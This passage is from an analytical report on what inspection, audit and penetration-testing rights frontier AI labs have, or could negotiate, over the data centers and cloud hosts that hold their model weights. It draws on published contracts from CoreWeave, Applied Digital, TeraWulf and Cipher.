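- The results are CoreWeave's confidential information. Results about parts of the system that follow OpenAI's own specifications are confidential to both companies.
- If a test interrupts the service, the interruption doesn't count as downtime under CoreWeave's service commitments.
- OpenAI must take reasonable safeguards to prevent its tests from causing a security incident.

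These conditions seem fair. If OpenAI's testers crash 500 servers for an afternoon, CoreWeave shouldn't have to compensate OpenAI for the lost hours. The shared confidentiality also protects OpenAI, because an attacker who learned of a flaw in a cluster built to OpenAI's specifications would know how to reach its models.

The agreement defines CoreWeave's systems broadly, as the equipment and infrastructure that CoreWeave, its suppliers and its subcontractors use to provide the service. This appears to include the management controllers and the control plane, where hyperscalers forbid testing or make testers stop once they have proved a flaw exists. The main text of OpenAI's agreement has no such stopping rule, no notice period and no limit on the number of tests. Testers who reached the login page of a management controller could therefore try to get past it.

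However, CoreWeave can't authorize an attack on equipment that belongs to someone else. If a landlord runs the door locks, OpenAI also needs the landlord's permission to test them. Testing a shared control plane could also expose the data of other customers, who have not agreed to the tests.

Section 3(c) also bars OpenAI from reverse engineering CoreWeave's systems. A tester could attack a management controller over the network, but might breach the agreement by reverse engineering its firmware to look for a backdoor. CoreWeave redacted parts of this section, so it may contain an exception.

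The attachments could narrow the testing right further, because under section 13(e) they override the main text if the two conflict. They include CoreWeave's acceptable use policy and security standards, and the filing gives only their titles. Either document could require notice before a test or prohibit testing certain systems.

Section 4(b) also doesn't require CoreWeave to fix what the testers find. If a finding shows that CoreWeave has broken the security standards it promised to follow, OpenAI can treat that as a breach of contract, but it has no obvious remedy for weaknesses those standards don't cover. OpenAI also can't warn other customers or investors, because the results are confidential.

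### Information and stricter security

Section 4(g) requires CoreWeave to protect the service at least as carefully as it protects its own data and to keep up with recognized industry standards. On reasonable request, CoreWeave must also provide information about the security standards it uses. This is much less than an audit right. OpenAI could ask how quickly CoreWeave cancels the badges of departing employees, but this section doesn't entitle it to see the badge records.

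If OpenAI wants stricter security than the agreed standards, section 4(g) treats this as a request for a new feature. Section 2(b) then requires CoreWeave to provide the feature unless doing so is technically or commercially impracticable. The two companies must first sign an order priced at CoreWeave's cost plus a margin similar to that on its other services.

Suppose OpenAI wants two people present whenever someone opens a rack at night, and this costs CoreWeave $2 million a year. At an assumed margin of 25%, OpenAI would pay $2.5 million. This arrangement answers the providers' complaint that audits lead to expensive demands, because the customer pays for whatever it requests. OpenAI might also be able to buy an inspection right this way if it could present regular inspections as a stricter security standard.

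The exception for impracticable requests is the weak point. If CoreWeave invokes it and OpenAI disagrees, they must meet within 10 days and agree on a reasonable alternative. The published text doesn't name an expert or arbitrator to decide the matter if they can't agree, so OpenAI might have to go to court in New York.

### Security incidents

Section 4(h) is closer to the strong audit clause described earlier. After a security incident, CoreWeave must notify OpenAI, cooperate fully with its investigation, preserve all related records and evidence, and plan with OpenAI how to prevent a repeat. CoreWeave redacted the deadline for notifying OpenAI.

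The definition of a security incident is useful to a lab because it covers unauthorized access to any of OpenAI's confidential information, which can include model weights as well as personal data. It also covers an unauthorized person entering a subcontractor's facility associated with that information, even if nobody can show that the intruder took anything.

But these duties begin with an incident, and a suspicion may not count as one. In the earlier example, a technician with permission to be in the data hall may have connected a laptop to the wrong server. CoreWeave could argue that no unauthorized access had occurred, so it had no duty to keep the camera recordings. CoreWeave must monitor its systems for suspicious activity, but the published text doesn't expressly require it to tell OpenAI about every suspicion.

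OpenAI also has few ways to force quick cooperation. Section 11(a) bars it from withholding money it owes, so it can't hold back part of a payment to make CoreWeave hand over the records. OpenAI can end the agreement if CoreWeave doesn't fix a material breach, but only after a notice period whose length CoreWeave redacted.

### Subcontractors and the missing audit clause

Under section 13(h), CoreWeave needs OpenAI's written approval, which can be an email, before it subcontracts a core part of the service. The requirement doesn't apply to CoreWeave's affiliates. CoreWeave is liable for what its subcontractors do and promises that they will follow the security standards.

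The approval right gives OpenAI some leverage over companies it has no contract with. If CoreWeave wants to hire a new firm to replace failed drives, OpenAI can withhold approval until the firm agrees to open its records. But OpenAI has to negotiate this each time, because the main text doesn't require subcontractors to accept OpenAI's testing right or any audit. CoreWeave redacted the names of the subcontractors OpenAI had already approved, so outsiders can't tell whether they include any landlords.

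The unredacted main text gives OpenAI no right to conduct an on-site audit or enter a data center. This proves little, because such a right would naturally go in the security standards in Exhibit E. The one faint hint that the companies expected visits is their definition of confidential information, which includes anything a party learns "through inspection or observation," though this may just be standard wording.

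### Meta's power to restrict access to its data

CoreWeave's December 2023 *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, which develops its own AI models, includes no testing right in its main text. Without CoreWeave's written approval, Meta may not reverse engineer the service or use it in a way that compromises its integrity or other users' confidentiality. These restrictions would rule out many penetration tests.

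Meta can put pressure on CoreWeave in a different way, by restricting its access to Meta's data. Section 5(b)(iii) lets Meta limit, suspend or end that access if Meta reasonably decides that CoreWeave has violated the agreement, or if CoreWeave fails to cooperate reasonably when Meta asks about CoreWeave's privacy and security practices. Meta doesn't need to prove data theft or go to court first.

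The agreement doesn't specify how Meta would cut off access to data on CoreWeave's own machines. Meta would probably have to withdraw the encryption keys, delete the data or move it elsewhere. If Meta asked who can log in to the management controllers and CoreWeave ignored the question for weeks, Meta could wipe its models from the cluster. But the chips would then sit idle while Meta kept paying, because the agreement also bars it from withholding money it owes. The power to cut off access is therefore most useful to a customer with spare computing capacity elsewhere.

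Meta's terms on new features are weaker than OpenAI's. CoreWeave "may choose" to provide a feature Meta requests, but must provide one OpenAI requests unless doing so is impracticable.

Meta has the better terms on subcontractors. CoreWeave needs Meta's approval to subcontract any part of the service, and each subcontractor must expressly accept CoreWeave's applicable obligations. If the unpublished security attachment gives Meta an audit right, this requirement might extend that right to the subcontractors. The main text of Meta's agreement overrides the attachments in a conflict, the reverse of OpenAI's. But the main text doesn't forbid audits, so an audit clause in an attachment would still be valid.

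The agreements also differ on damages. OpenAI's agreement sets no cap on damages for a breach of confidentiality, but it caps damages for a breach of the security standards at a redacted amount. If model weights were stolen, the two sides would probably argue about which kind of breach had occurred. Meta's agreement favors CoreWeave on this point because it specifies that a breach of its security section is not a breach of confidentiality, so a cap normally applies.

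Two contracts are too few to show that customers gained better security terms between 2023 and 2025, particularly without the security attachments. OpenAI was also renting bare metal, and may have wanted more freedom to test because it did more of the work itself.

### CoreWeave's lease from Applied Digital

CoreWeave's own leases limit the access it can pass on to customers. *Form 8-K/A* (2025), filed by the data center developer Applied Digital, contains a lease that CoreWeave signed in August 2025 for a building with six data halls of 25 megawatts each.

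CoreWeave may enter its space at any hour, subject to the landlord's entry controls. It can also enter a data hall to inspect it before the handover, which would be a good time to check the locks and cage walls. The landlord must provide guards around the clock, key card entry and video surveillance. The detailed security requirements are in a schedule that Applied Digital left out of the filing.

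The heading of section 7 ends with the word "Audits," but the visible text beneath it contains no audit clause. The clause may be redacted, or the lawyers may have deleted it and forgotten to change the heading. The section does require the landlord to obtain certain security certifications, whose names Applied Digital redacted, within six months after the lease term begins for the first hall. CoreWeave could therefore run a customer's models there for months before the landlord obtains the certifications.

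Applied Digital also redacted the terms on the landlord's own entry to CoreWeave's space. The landlord maintains the liquid cooling and power units that serve the halls, so its technicians presumably have to go in. The filing doesn't show whether CoreWeave's staff must accompany them, which a lab would want to know.

A lab that rents servers from CoreWeave has no rights of its own against this landlord. If the lab installs its own equipment, its rights against the landlord cannot exceed CoreWeave's under section 10.5. CoreWeave could probably take a lab's inspectors into the halls, because the lease includes "invitees" among the people for whom CoreWeave is responsible, which suggests that it may bring guests. But the lab needs CoreWeave to promise to do this, and to promise separately to request the landlord's gate records and recordings.

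The lease also restricts a sale of the building to CoreWeave's competitors. This doesn't automatically protect a lab from having a rival AI company as its landlord. But CoreWeave may add a limited number of companies to the list of competitors, so a lab could ask CoreWeave to add the lab's rivals.

### Access to Fluidstack's sites

The chain of companies is longer at Lake Mariner, where Fluidstack hosts Anthropic. According to TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement* (2025), the landowner leases the land to a second company, which leases it to a third, which leases the data center to Fluidstack. An auditor who wants the gate records may have to find out which company keeps them.

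The agreement sets out what happens if Google takes over Fluidstack's lease. TeraWulf attached the lease to the agreement but left its text out of the filing, so outsiders can't read Fluidstack's ordinary inspection rights. The agreement also mentions a separate "Site Access Agreement" between Fluidstack or an affiliate and certain companies with equipment at the site. That document probably matters most to a lab there, but it isn't in the filing either.

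Google's takeover terms give some large Fluidstack customers continued access if Google becomes the tenant. Google must offer this access to any customer that had hired Fluidstack for colocation and managed services needing at least 200 megawatts and still has equipment at the site. The access lasts up to 12 months, or until the lease's initial term ends if that is sooner. The customer can use the space and remove its equipment, but must follow Google's security policies and let Google's representatives be present at all times.

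The agreement doesn't name this customer, but Anthropic is the obvious candidate. If so, Google's staff could accompany Anthropic's engineers while they worked on the machines that run Claude. It is reasonable for Google to supervise visitors to a building it has just taken over, but equally reasonable for Anthropic not to want a competitor in the room. The agreement gives the customer no right to audit Google.

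Google may also enter the building without taking over the lease. If Google buys equipment covered by the site access agreement, Fluidstack must give it access for four months to remove that equipment. Any lab that still has machines in the same hall should insist on having its own people present when Google enters.

Cipher's *Recognition Agreement* (2025) sets almost identical access terms for another Fluidstack site, in Colorado City, Texas. One difference is that if Fluidstack becomes insolvent or fails to pay the rent, the landlord and Google first have 90 days to agree on another tenant. A company that a lab has never dealt with could then take over the data hall, so the lab's contract with Fluidstack should require any successor to accept the same access terms.

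### The contracts compared

The table covers only what is visible in the filings, so "none visible" doesn't mean that the customer has no such right.

| Contract | Entry and inspection | Audit | Penetration testing | Important parts missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI with CoreWeave, May 2025 | None visible | None visible; information about security standards on request | Allowed on CoreWeave's systems, with conditions | Security standards, incident deadline, subcontractors' names |
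| Meta with CoreWeave, December 2023 | None visible | None visible; Meta can restrict access to its data if CoreWeave doesn't answer security questions | None visible | Security standards, incident deadline |
| CoreWeave with Applied Digital, August 2025 | CoreWeave may enter at any hour and inspect halls before handover | Heading only; landlord must obtain certifications | None visible | Security schedule, names of certifications, landlord's entry terms |
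| Fluidstack with TeraWulf, August 2025 | Supervised access for a large customer if Google takes over | None visible | None visible | The lease, site access agreement |
| Fluidstack with Cipher, September 2025 | Almost the same as at TeraWulf's site | None visible | None visible | The lease, site access agreement |

### Why so much is missing

US securities rules require listed companies to file their material contracts, but generally exempt contracts made in the ordinary course of business unless the company depends heavily on them. A neocloud with a few very large customers may therefore have to file its agreements with them, while a hyperscaler with millions of customers may not have to file its contract with an AI lab, even one worth billions.

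The public contracts are therefore unrepresentative. They come mostly from smaller suppliers that badly need their customers, so their terms may be more generous than any a hyperscaler would accept.

Companies can also remove information from the contracts they do file. Applied Digital redacted passages under Item 601(b)(10)(iv) of Regulation S-K, part of the SEC's disclosure rules, on the grounds that the information is not material and is of a type the company treats as private or confidential. It also left out whole schedules under Item 601(a)(5) and agreed to give the SEC a copy of any of them on request, so the SEC could read a security schedule omitted this way even though the public can't. TeraWulf (2025) also used Item 601(a)(5) to omit attachments.

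"Material" here means important to investors. The name of a landlord's security certificate may not affect the share price, even if a lab would refuse to use the building without it. Some of the secrecy also has a security reason, since a published schedule of guards and cameras would help a thief. Companies can also leave out that a customer has an audit right, though confirming this would hardly help a thief.

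Customers may influence which contract terms become public. CoreWeave's May agreement with OpenAI requires CoreWeave to get OpenAI's consent before filing the agreement's terms with the SEC, though OpenAI can't withhold consent unreasonably. This published agreement may not govern all the computing power that OpenAI rents from CoreWeave, because a CoreWeave loan document on the website of Boardroom Alpha, a financial data company, refers to an earlier OpenAI agreement from March 2025.

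Microsoft's arrangements with neoclouds are harder to examine. BamSEC's *CoreWeave Inc*, a list of the company's filed contracts as of May 2026, includes no title that identifies Microsoft as the customer, but several titles are generic, so one of those agreements could still be with Microsoft. IREN (2025), a data center company, announced a five-year contract worth about $9.7 billion to supply Microsoft with Nvidia chips at a campus in Childress, Texas. The announcement does not indicate who may inspect the data halls.

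Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are not public. Outsiders know the price and the notice period, but not whether Anthropic may enter the Colossus buildings, read their access records or test the management network.

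## What a frontier lab can obtain under each hosting arrangement

A lab can expect to inspect more if it fills more of the building and asks earlier. In a shared hyperscaler region, a lab gets assurance reports and permission to test its own environment, but little else. In a building leased or built for the lab, it can probably send its own people in at any hour. The arrangements in between are harder to judge because few of the contracts are public.

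In the table, "documented" means a published contract or policy answers the question for a lab or a similar customer. "Inferred" means the answer follows from related evidence, and "unknown" means the public evidence doesn't support an answer.

| Right | Shared hyperscaler region | Dedicated hyperscaler cluster | Neocloud bare metal | Building leased or built for the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance reports | Yes (documented) | Yes, but they may omit the site (inferred) | Usually (inferred) | Yes, from the landlord (documented) |
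| Guided visits | No at AWS (documented) | Possible (inferred) | Likely, if the landlord agrees (inferred) | Yes (documented) |
| The lab's own auditor on site | Narrow right at Microsoft and Google (documented) | Unknown | Unknown | Likely (inferred) |
| Tests of the tenant environment | Yes (documented) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (documented) | Yes (inferred) |
| Tests of the provider's systems | Not without special permission (documented) | Joint exercises possible (inferred) | Yes at CoreWeave (documented) | Possible (inferred) |
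| Permanent staff on site | No (inferred) | Unknown | Unknown | Likely (inferred) |

### The four arrangements

Anthropic offers Claude through all three hyperscalers' shared clouds. In April 2026, when it announced a larger deal with Amazon, Anthropic reported that more than 100,000 customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for renting AI models. The deal also adds capacity for running Claude in Asia and Europe. Each new region puts the weights in more data centers, and a lab could hardly visit them all often enough to learn much. In a shared cloud, a lab may gain more by limiting where its weights can run than by negotiating for the right to visit.

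Dedicated clusters are more promising. Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years to AWS technologies in return for up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity. It was already using over a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. A customer of this size can fill whole buildings, which removes the objection about other tenants. The trade-secret objection should be weaker too. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, cited the companies' joint progress on custom chips, so Anthropic's engineers presumably know a lot about Trainium already. The shared control plane and staff remain an obstacle.

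Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing doesn't show whether the company may audit these clusters. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 33 exhibits that came with the filing in October 2026. They include a chip lease, several financing agreements and two office leases, but Rijo doesn't identify any of them as a hosting contract.

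OpenAI's right to penetration-test CoreWeave's systems is the best precedent for labs that rent bare metal from a neocloud. Another lab can point to that contract, which makes it hard for its own host to argue that no neocloud could accept such tests. A lab's ability to visit the data center depends more on the neocloud's landlord. CoreWeave's lease from Applied Digital appears to let CoreWeave bring guests, but another neocloud's lease may not.

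SpaceX's clusters resemble a neocloud's, though it isn't public whether Anthropic gets bare metal there. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity at the Colossus 1 data center, so other customers' machines should not obstruct an inspection. Colossus II is harder to inspect. According to the passage Willison quotes, SpaceX was training its own model, Grok 5, there when it filed for its listing, so it would have good reason to keep a competitor's inspectors away from that part of the site.

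Anthropic now wants to make more use of the last arrangement. Under a program called Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power and manage the data centers (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic leases the chips and has them hosted in dedicated facilities. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the first of these facilities opened in 2026 and that the prospectus names Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services.

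A direct lease gives a lab the tenant's rights. CoreWeave can enter the space it leases from Applied Digital at any hour, and a lab with a similar lease could presumably bring in an auditor at any hour too. If Fluidstack holds the lease instead, the lab gets only the access that Fluidstack passes on. Access may also depend on who owns the data center. *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026) reports that the investors Macquarie and GIC will fund a group of US data centers that Anthropic will rent. Neither investor develops frontier models, so they have less reason than Google to hide the equipment from their tenant.

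A direct lease also makes permanent on-site staff practical. Keeping two people there at all hours, including weekends and holidays, takes about ten employees. At an assumed $250,000 each, they would cost $2.5 million a year. They could watch every repair and check serial numbers as parts arrive, which an auditor who visits once a year can't do. However, this would give ten more people physical access to the lab's machines, and the lab would have to vet them as carefully as the host's technicians.

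### The lab's leverage and its limits

A developer often needs a tenant's promise to pay rent before it can borrow the money to build, so a lab has its best chance of getting inspection rights before it signs the lease. Global Data Center Hub reports that by June 30, 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Before Anthropic signed each lease, the developer may have had land and drawings but no loan.

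Security changes are also cheapest then. An architect can extend a cage wall to the ceiling on a drawing in a few minutes, but once the hall is running, workers have to fit the extra panels around pipes and cables above servers that the lab doesn't want to switch off. The lab can also specify separate corridors, cameras and a room for its own staff at the design stage.

Anthropic secures buildings early and commits to most of the chips later, so it negotiates twice and has time to arrange inspections. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of Google's chips, which should start running in 2027. It could have used the months in between to agree on inspections, but it hasn't disclosed whether it did.

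A lab that postpones the audit clause until after signing loses most of its leverage, because it can't leave its landlord and has to ask for the clause as a favor. Some of Anthropic's power and data center arrangements last 20 years. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts these commitments with the freedom of Anthropic's own customers to leave.

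The chip shortage weakens the lab's bargaining position even before it signs a contract. Anthropic told investors that demand for its products has consistently exceeded its available computing power. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on computing, or about two dollars of revenue per dollar of computing. At that rate, each month of delay in getting capacity that costs $1 billion a month could cost it roughly $2 billion in sales. The real loss might be smaller, since chips used for training don't earn money immediately. Even so, a lab's executives may be tempted to drop an audit clause that holds up a deal for a few weeks.

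Labs face another problem when their hosts are also rivals. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, invest in it, buy its products and compete with it. Anthropic warned investors that these companies might put their own computing needs first, and that they could learn about its business from what it rents. A host can learn more from an audit request: if a lab asks for extra cameras on 12 racks, the host can guess which racks hold the lab's most valuable models.

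A host that has invested in a lab has a financial reason to protect the lab's model weights. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic before the April deal, when it invested another $5 billion and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more. Its stake could lose value if someone stole Claude's weights. This may make Amazon more willing to improve security, though not necessarily to let Anthropic check the results.

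The same investments give the hosts leverage over the lab. According to Rijo, some of Google's and Amazon's funding depends on milestones, which include revenue targets for Google and units of computing capacity for Amazon. The figures are redacted. Anthropic might therefore delay its own funding by refusing to accept a new cluster until the cluster passes inspection. The hosts' voting power as shareholders is a smaller concern, because the holders of Anthropic's non-voting shares are mainly "strategic business partners," according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

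On balance, a lab has enough leverage to win serious inspection rights at a site that a developer hasn't yet financed. It has much less when it needs chips that are already running, and least when the owner has its own use for them.

### SpaceX's 90-day exit clause

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX show how hard it is to use leverage over running chips. In May the price was $1.25 billion a month, but the two companies have since changed the terms. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares the companies' filings, reports that Anthropic has now agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Neither company can cancel during the initial periods, which end in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. After that, either can leave on 90 days' notice.

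Anthropic seems to be in a strong position because it could leave within months if SpaceX refused an inspection, which a tenant with a 20-year lease can't do. Its departure would also cost SpaceX a lot of revenue. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was the unnamed customer that provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

But SpaceX can use the clause too, and it may have less to lose if the contract ends. It told the US securities regulator that it could easily give the capacity to other customers, because frontier AI computing is so scarce, or use it for its own models. Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence on Anthropic, since it was explaining why it did not need to file the contracts. But the shortage is real, and Anthropic has described it too.

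Anthropic would have trouble replacing the capacity quickly. It has $213.8 billion of computing commitments that can be terminated or that depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals. Only $4.3 billion of that is due by the end of September 2027, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If SpaceX gave notice as soon as it could, Anthropic might lose the clusters before many of their replacements were ready. The exit clause therefore probably makes it harder for Anthropic to insist on inspections, at least through 2027. It also gives SpaceX little reason to rebuild anything for a tenant that could soon be gone.

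Leaving would also be a slow and expensive response to a break-in. Anthropic could delete its weights the same day, but if it still owed fees for the notice period, it would pay about $9 billion for machines it no longer trusted. A contract with a short exit clause should let the lab leave immediately, without further payment, if the host refuses to investigate a suspected intrusion.

### Using banks' audit rights

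A lab can use its customers' regulatory requirements to negotiate audit rights with its cloud host. Suppose an EU bank contracts with Anthropic to use Claude to decide which payments to block as fraudulent. If this counts as a critical or important function, the bank's audit and inspection rights under DORA must also cover the subcontractors supporting that function, which probably include the company whose servers run Claude. Anthropic then has to obtain those rights from its host or turn down the work.

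The lab's negotiator can use the bank's argument that the law doesn't allow the customer to drop the clause. Banks' business is also worth having. Anthropic has released ten plugins and other tools for financial and insurance firms. A bank that can't get the contract it needs can buy from another lab.

This approach has several limits:

- The rights belong to the bank and its supervisor. To benefit, the lab has to add itself to the clause, or at least secure the right to accompany the auditors and read their findings.
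- They cover only the machines that support the bank's work, so they don't reach a separate training cluster. Claude's weights are on the machines that serve the bank, however, so checking those machines would help to protect them.
- The host can contain the demand by granting the rights in one European region and requiring the lab to serve all its banks from there.
- A bank that buys Claude through AWS may have its contract with AWS instead of Anthropic. The rights would then flow down from AWS to Anthropic, and the bank might be entitled to inspect the lab.

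Hyperscalers already have special terms for banks, so the argument will get a lab little from them that a bank couldn't get itself. It should be more useful with a neocloud that has never served a regulated firm. None of the published contracts between labs and hosts visibly passes down a bank's audit rights, so it is unknown whether any lab has tried this.

### What Anthropic has promised about its hosts

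A lab's safety policy can commit it to checking its hosts, but Anthropic's policy now covers them in less detail than it used to. The May 2025 edition required Anthropic to document how its models would meet its security standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards, and to plan for independent audits and tests by expert attackers. It didn't require Anthropic to inspect hosts.

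The edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July contains no such requirement and doesn't mention cloud hosts. It does require a designated officer to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. Anthropic also promises to keep its protections at least as strong as before and to describe them in regular risk reports. But it may redact those reports to honor contracts with other companies, so the public might never learn of a good inspection right that Anthropic obtained.

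Habryka's dispute with Anthropic was about who counts as an insider under the policy's 2025 wording. The policy excluded a hyperscaler's staff with access to the machines if they count as insiders. Otherwise, Anthropic's promise about corporate espionage teams covered such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Anthropic's Jason Clinton later defended the company by pointing to a May 2025 amendment to the policy. The policy had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the amendment extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. The other Anthropic employee argued that people with authorized access are normally called insiders, whichever company employs them.

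That is a reasonable use of the word, but the policy's text fits Habryka's reading better. The policy defines sophisticated insiders in a footnote to the phrase "internal employees." In the changelog, Anthropic justified the amendment partly by citing the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model, a phrase that would not naturally describe the staff of three hyperscalers.

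Another participant defended the hosts on technical grounds. AWS designed its Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its virtual servers, so that its staff cannot log in and read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claims. Habryka still doubted that the hardware could withstand unlimited physical access. The TEE.fail attack makes that worry more plausible, though it doesn't show that Nitro has the same weakness.

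The Anthropic employee said he would push for clearer wording in the next edition. Instead, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the current text no longer lists which attackers the security standard covers. The risk report from the same month doesn't resolve the question either, so Anthropic has never made clear in public whether it aims to protect Claude from its hosts' staff. A lab that doesn't plan for theft by a host has little reason to use its leverage in negotiations to get inspection rights.

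In the July edition, Anthropic recommends that developers defend the weights of the most capable models against the strongest attackers who are not part of a credible industry-wide safety regime. Members would not have to treat one another as threats, so if Anthropic and a rival host such as Google both joined, Anthropic could worry less about theft by Google. But no such binding regime exists yet, and Anthropic would need some way to check that Google was complying.

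### What SL5 and SF Compute require

A lab that wants to inspect its hosts can borrow from two published sets of requirements. The more demanding is SL5, or Security Level 5, meant to withstand the most serious operations of the world's most capable cyber powers. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings, because a lab can't add them quickly once it needs them.

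The rules for buildings draw on the US government's standards for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Every machine with network access to the protected models must be inside a "Red Zone," where:

- the walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them
- interlocking doors stop anyone from following an authorized person in
- shielding blocks the signals that equipment gives off, and wireless devices are banned
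- two people with the highest internal clearance must be present at all times
- everyone else, including suppliers' technicians, needs a constant escort with that clearance, who logs what they do

In an ordinary hosting arrangement, the escort rule would require the lab to either vet the host's technicians to the highest level or keep its own staff on site to accompany them. Permanent on-site staff would then be close to necessary, though no published contract between a lab and a host visibly allows them.

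The draft also requires the lab to inspect critical hardware components before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. The lab must test a sample of AI chips before accepting them, to confirm that their security features work. Security requirements must also bind relevant subcontractors, and the lab must look into its suppliers' suppliers.

The draft gives less attention to testing. It does not separately require penetration tests of the host, although it builds on other high-security standards and includes tests of whether data can leave the network. Its main defense against theft is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At a limit of one megabyte per second, copying a two-terabyte model would take 23 days. A lab can check such a limit by trying to exceed it.

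The weakest part is the approval of the finished site. The organization's own chief security officer or site manager decides whether the building meets the standard, and Thiergart and colleagues list the value of this self-certification as an open question. At a hosted site, the officer might work for the host, so a lab should reserve final approval for itself or an independent inspector.

SL5 suits a building that a lab uses for its own research. A shared hyperscaler region could not meet SL5, which requires a network with no outside connections. The published list of contributors includes senior security staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Fluidstack, but nobody identified as a current hyperscaler employee. The list is unfinished, and being on it doesn't imply endorsement, so it is weak evidence of what any host would accept.

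SF Compute, which sells time on AI chips, asks much less of data centers that want to house its equipment. The mandatory conditions in its *Colo Requirements* (2026) include physical or virtual inspection on request, access at any hour, visitor logs, a secure entrance, and three certifications: SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and PCI-DSS, a standard for protecting payment card data. A perimeter fence and a dedicated cage are desirable but not required.

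These requirements are for sites of about 2 megawatts, enough for 1,024 chips. The first stage of Anthropic's River Bend campus is more than 100 times larger. If a buyer as small as SF Compute thinks it can demand inspection on request, a frontier lab should be able to demand it too. But SF Compute hasn't published how many landlords have agreed, and it doesn't list penetration tests or the same rights from subcontractors among its requirements. A landlord might also offer only a video tour.

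SF Compute may still do business with a site that falls short of its mandatory requirements if the site commits to meeting them by a deadline, such as 60 days. Its contracts also cite a fixed version of the requirements list, so a landlord can't later dispute which requirements it accepted. A lab could use the same method for its own security schedule.

### What to ask for, in order

A lab short of chips will have to give up some of its requests. This list starts with the requests it should give up last, because they preserve evidence or reveal an intrusion while the lab can still respond. Controlling its own encryption keys complements all of these requests.

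1. After a suspected intrusion, the host preserves records and equipment within hours and admits the lab's investigators within a day. Fallback: the host preserves everything, and an independent firm that both sides have already approved investigates.
2. The host sends the lab a continuous record of everyone who enters the data hall, uses a management controller or runs a command on the lab's machines. Fallback: a monthly record without other customers' entries, which an auditor checks for gaps.
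3. Landlords, guard companies and repair firms grant the lab the same rights before their staff get access. Fallback: the lab can veto new subcontractors, as OpenAI can for core parts of CoreWeave's service.
4. The lab inspects and attacks the cluster before handover, and can refuse it until the host repairs serious faults. Fallback: the lab accepts the cluster but keeps its weights off it, and pays reduced rent, until the host finishes the repairs.
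5. The lab may test any of the host's systems that can reach its machines. Fallback: joint exercises on agreed dates, with the host's engineers ready to stop a test that could affect other customers.
6. The lab's own auditor visits at least once a year, and the lab can choose the date at short notice. Fallback: an outside firm inspects the building for the lab, and a pooled audit with other labs covers the shared control plane.
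7. The lab keeps staff on site who watch whenever anyone opens one of its racks. Fallback: two of the host's employees attend every repair, and the lab can watch through a live camera.
8. When the contract ends, the lab watches the host destroy or wipe every drive. Fallback: an independent inspector checks the drives' serial numbers against the inventory and confirms their destruction.
9. The host's yearly assurance report covers the lab's building by name. Fallback: the host's auditor confirms in writing which sites it visited and which controls it tested there.
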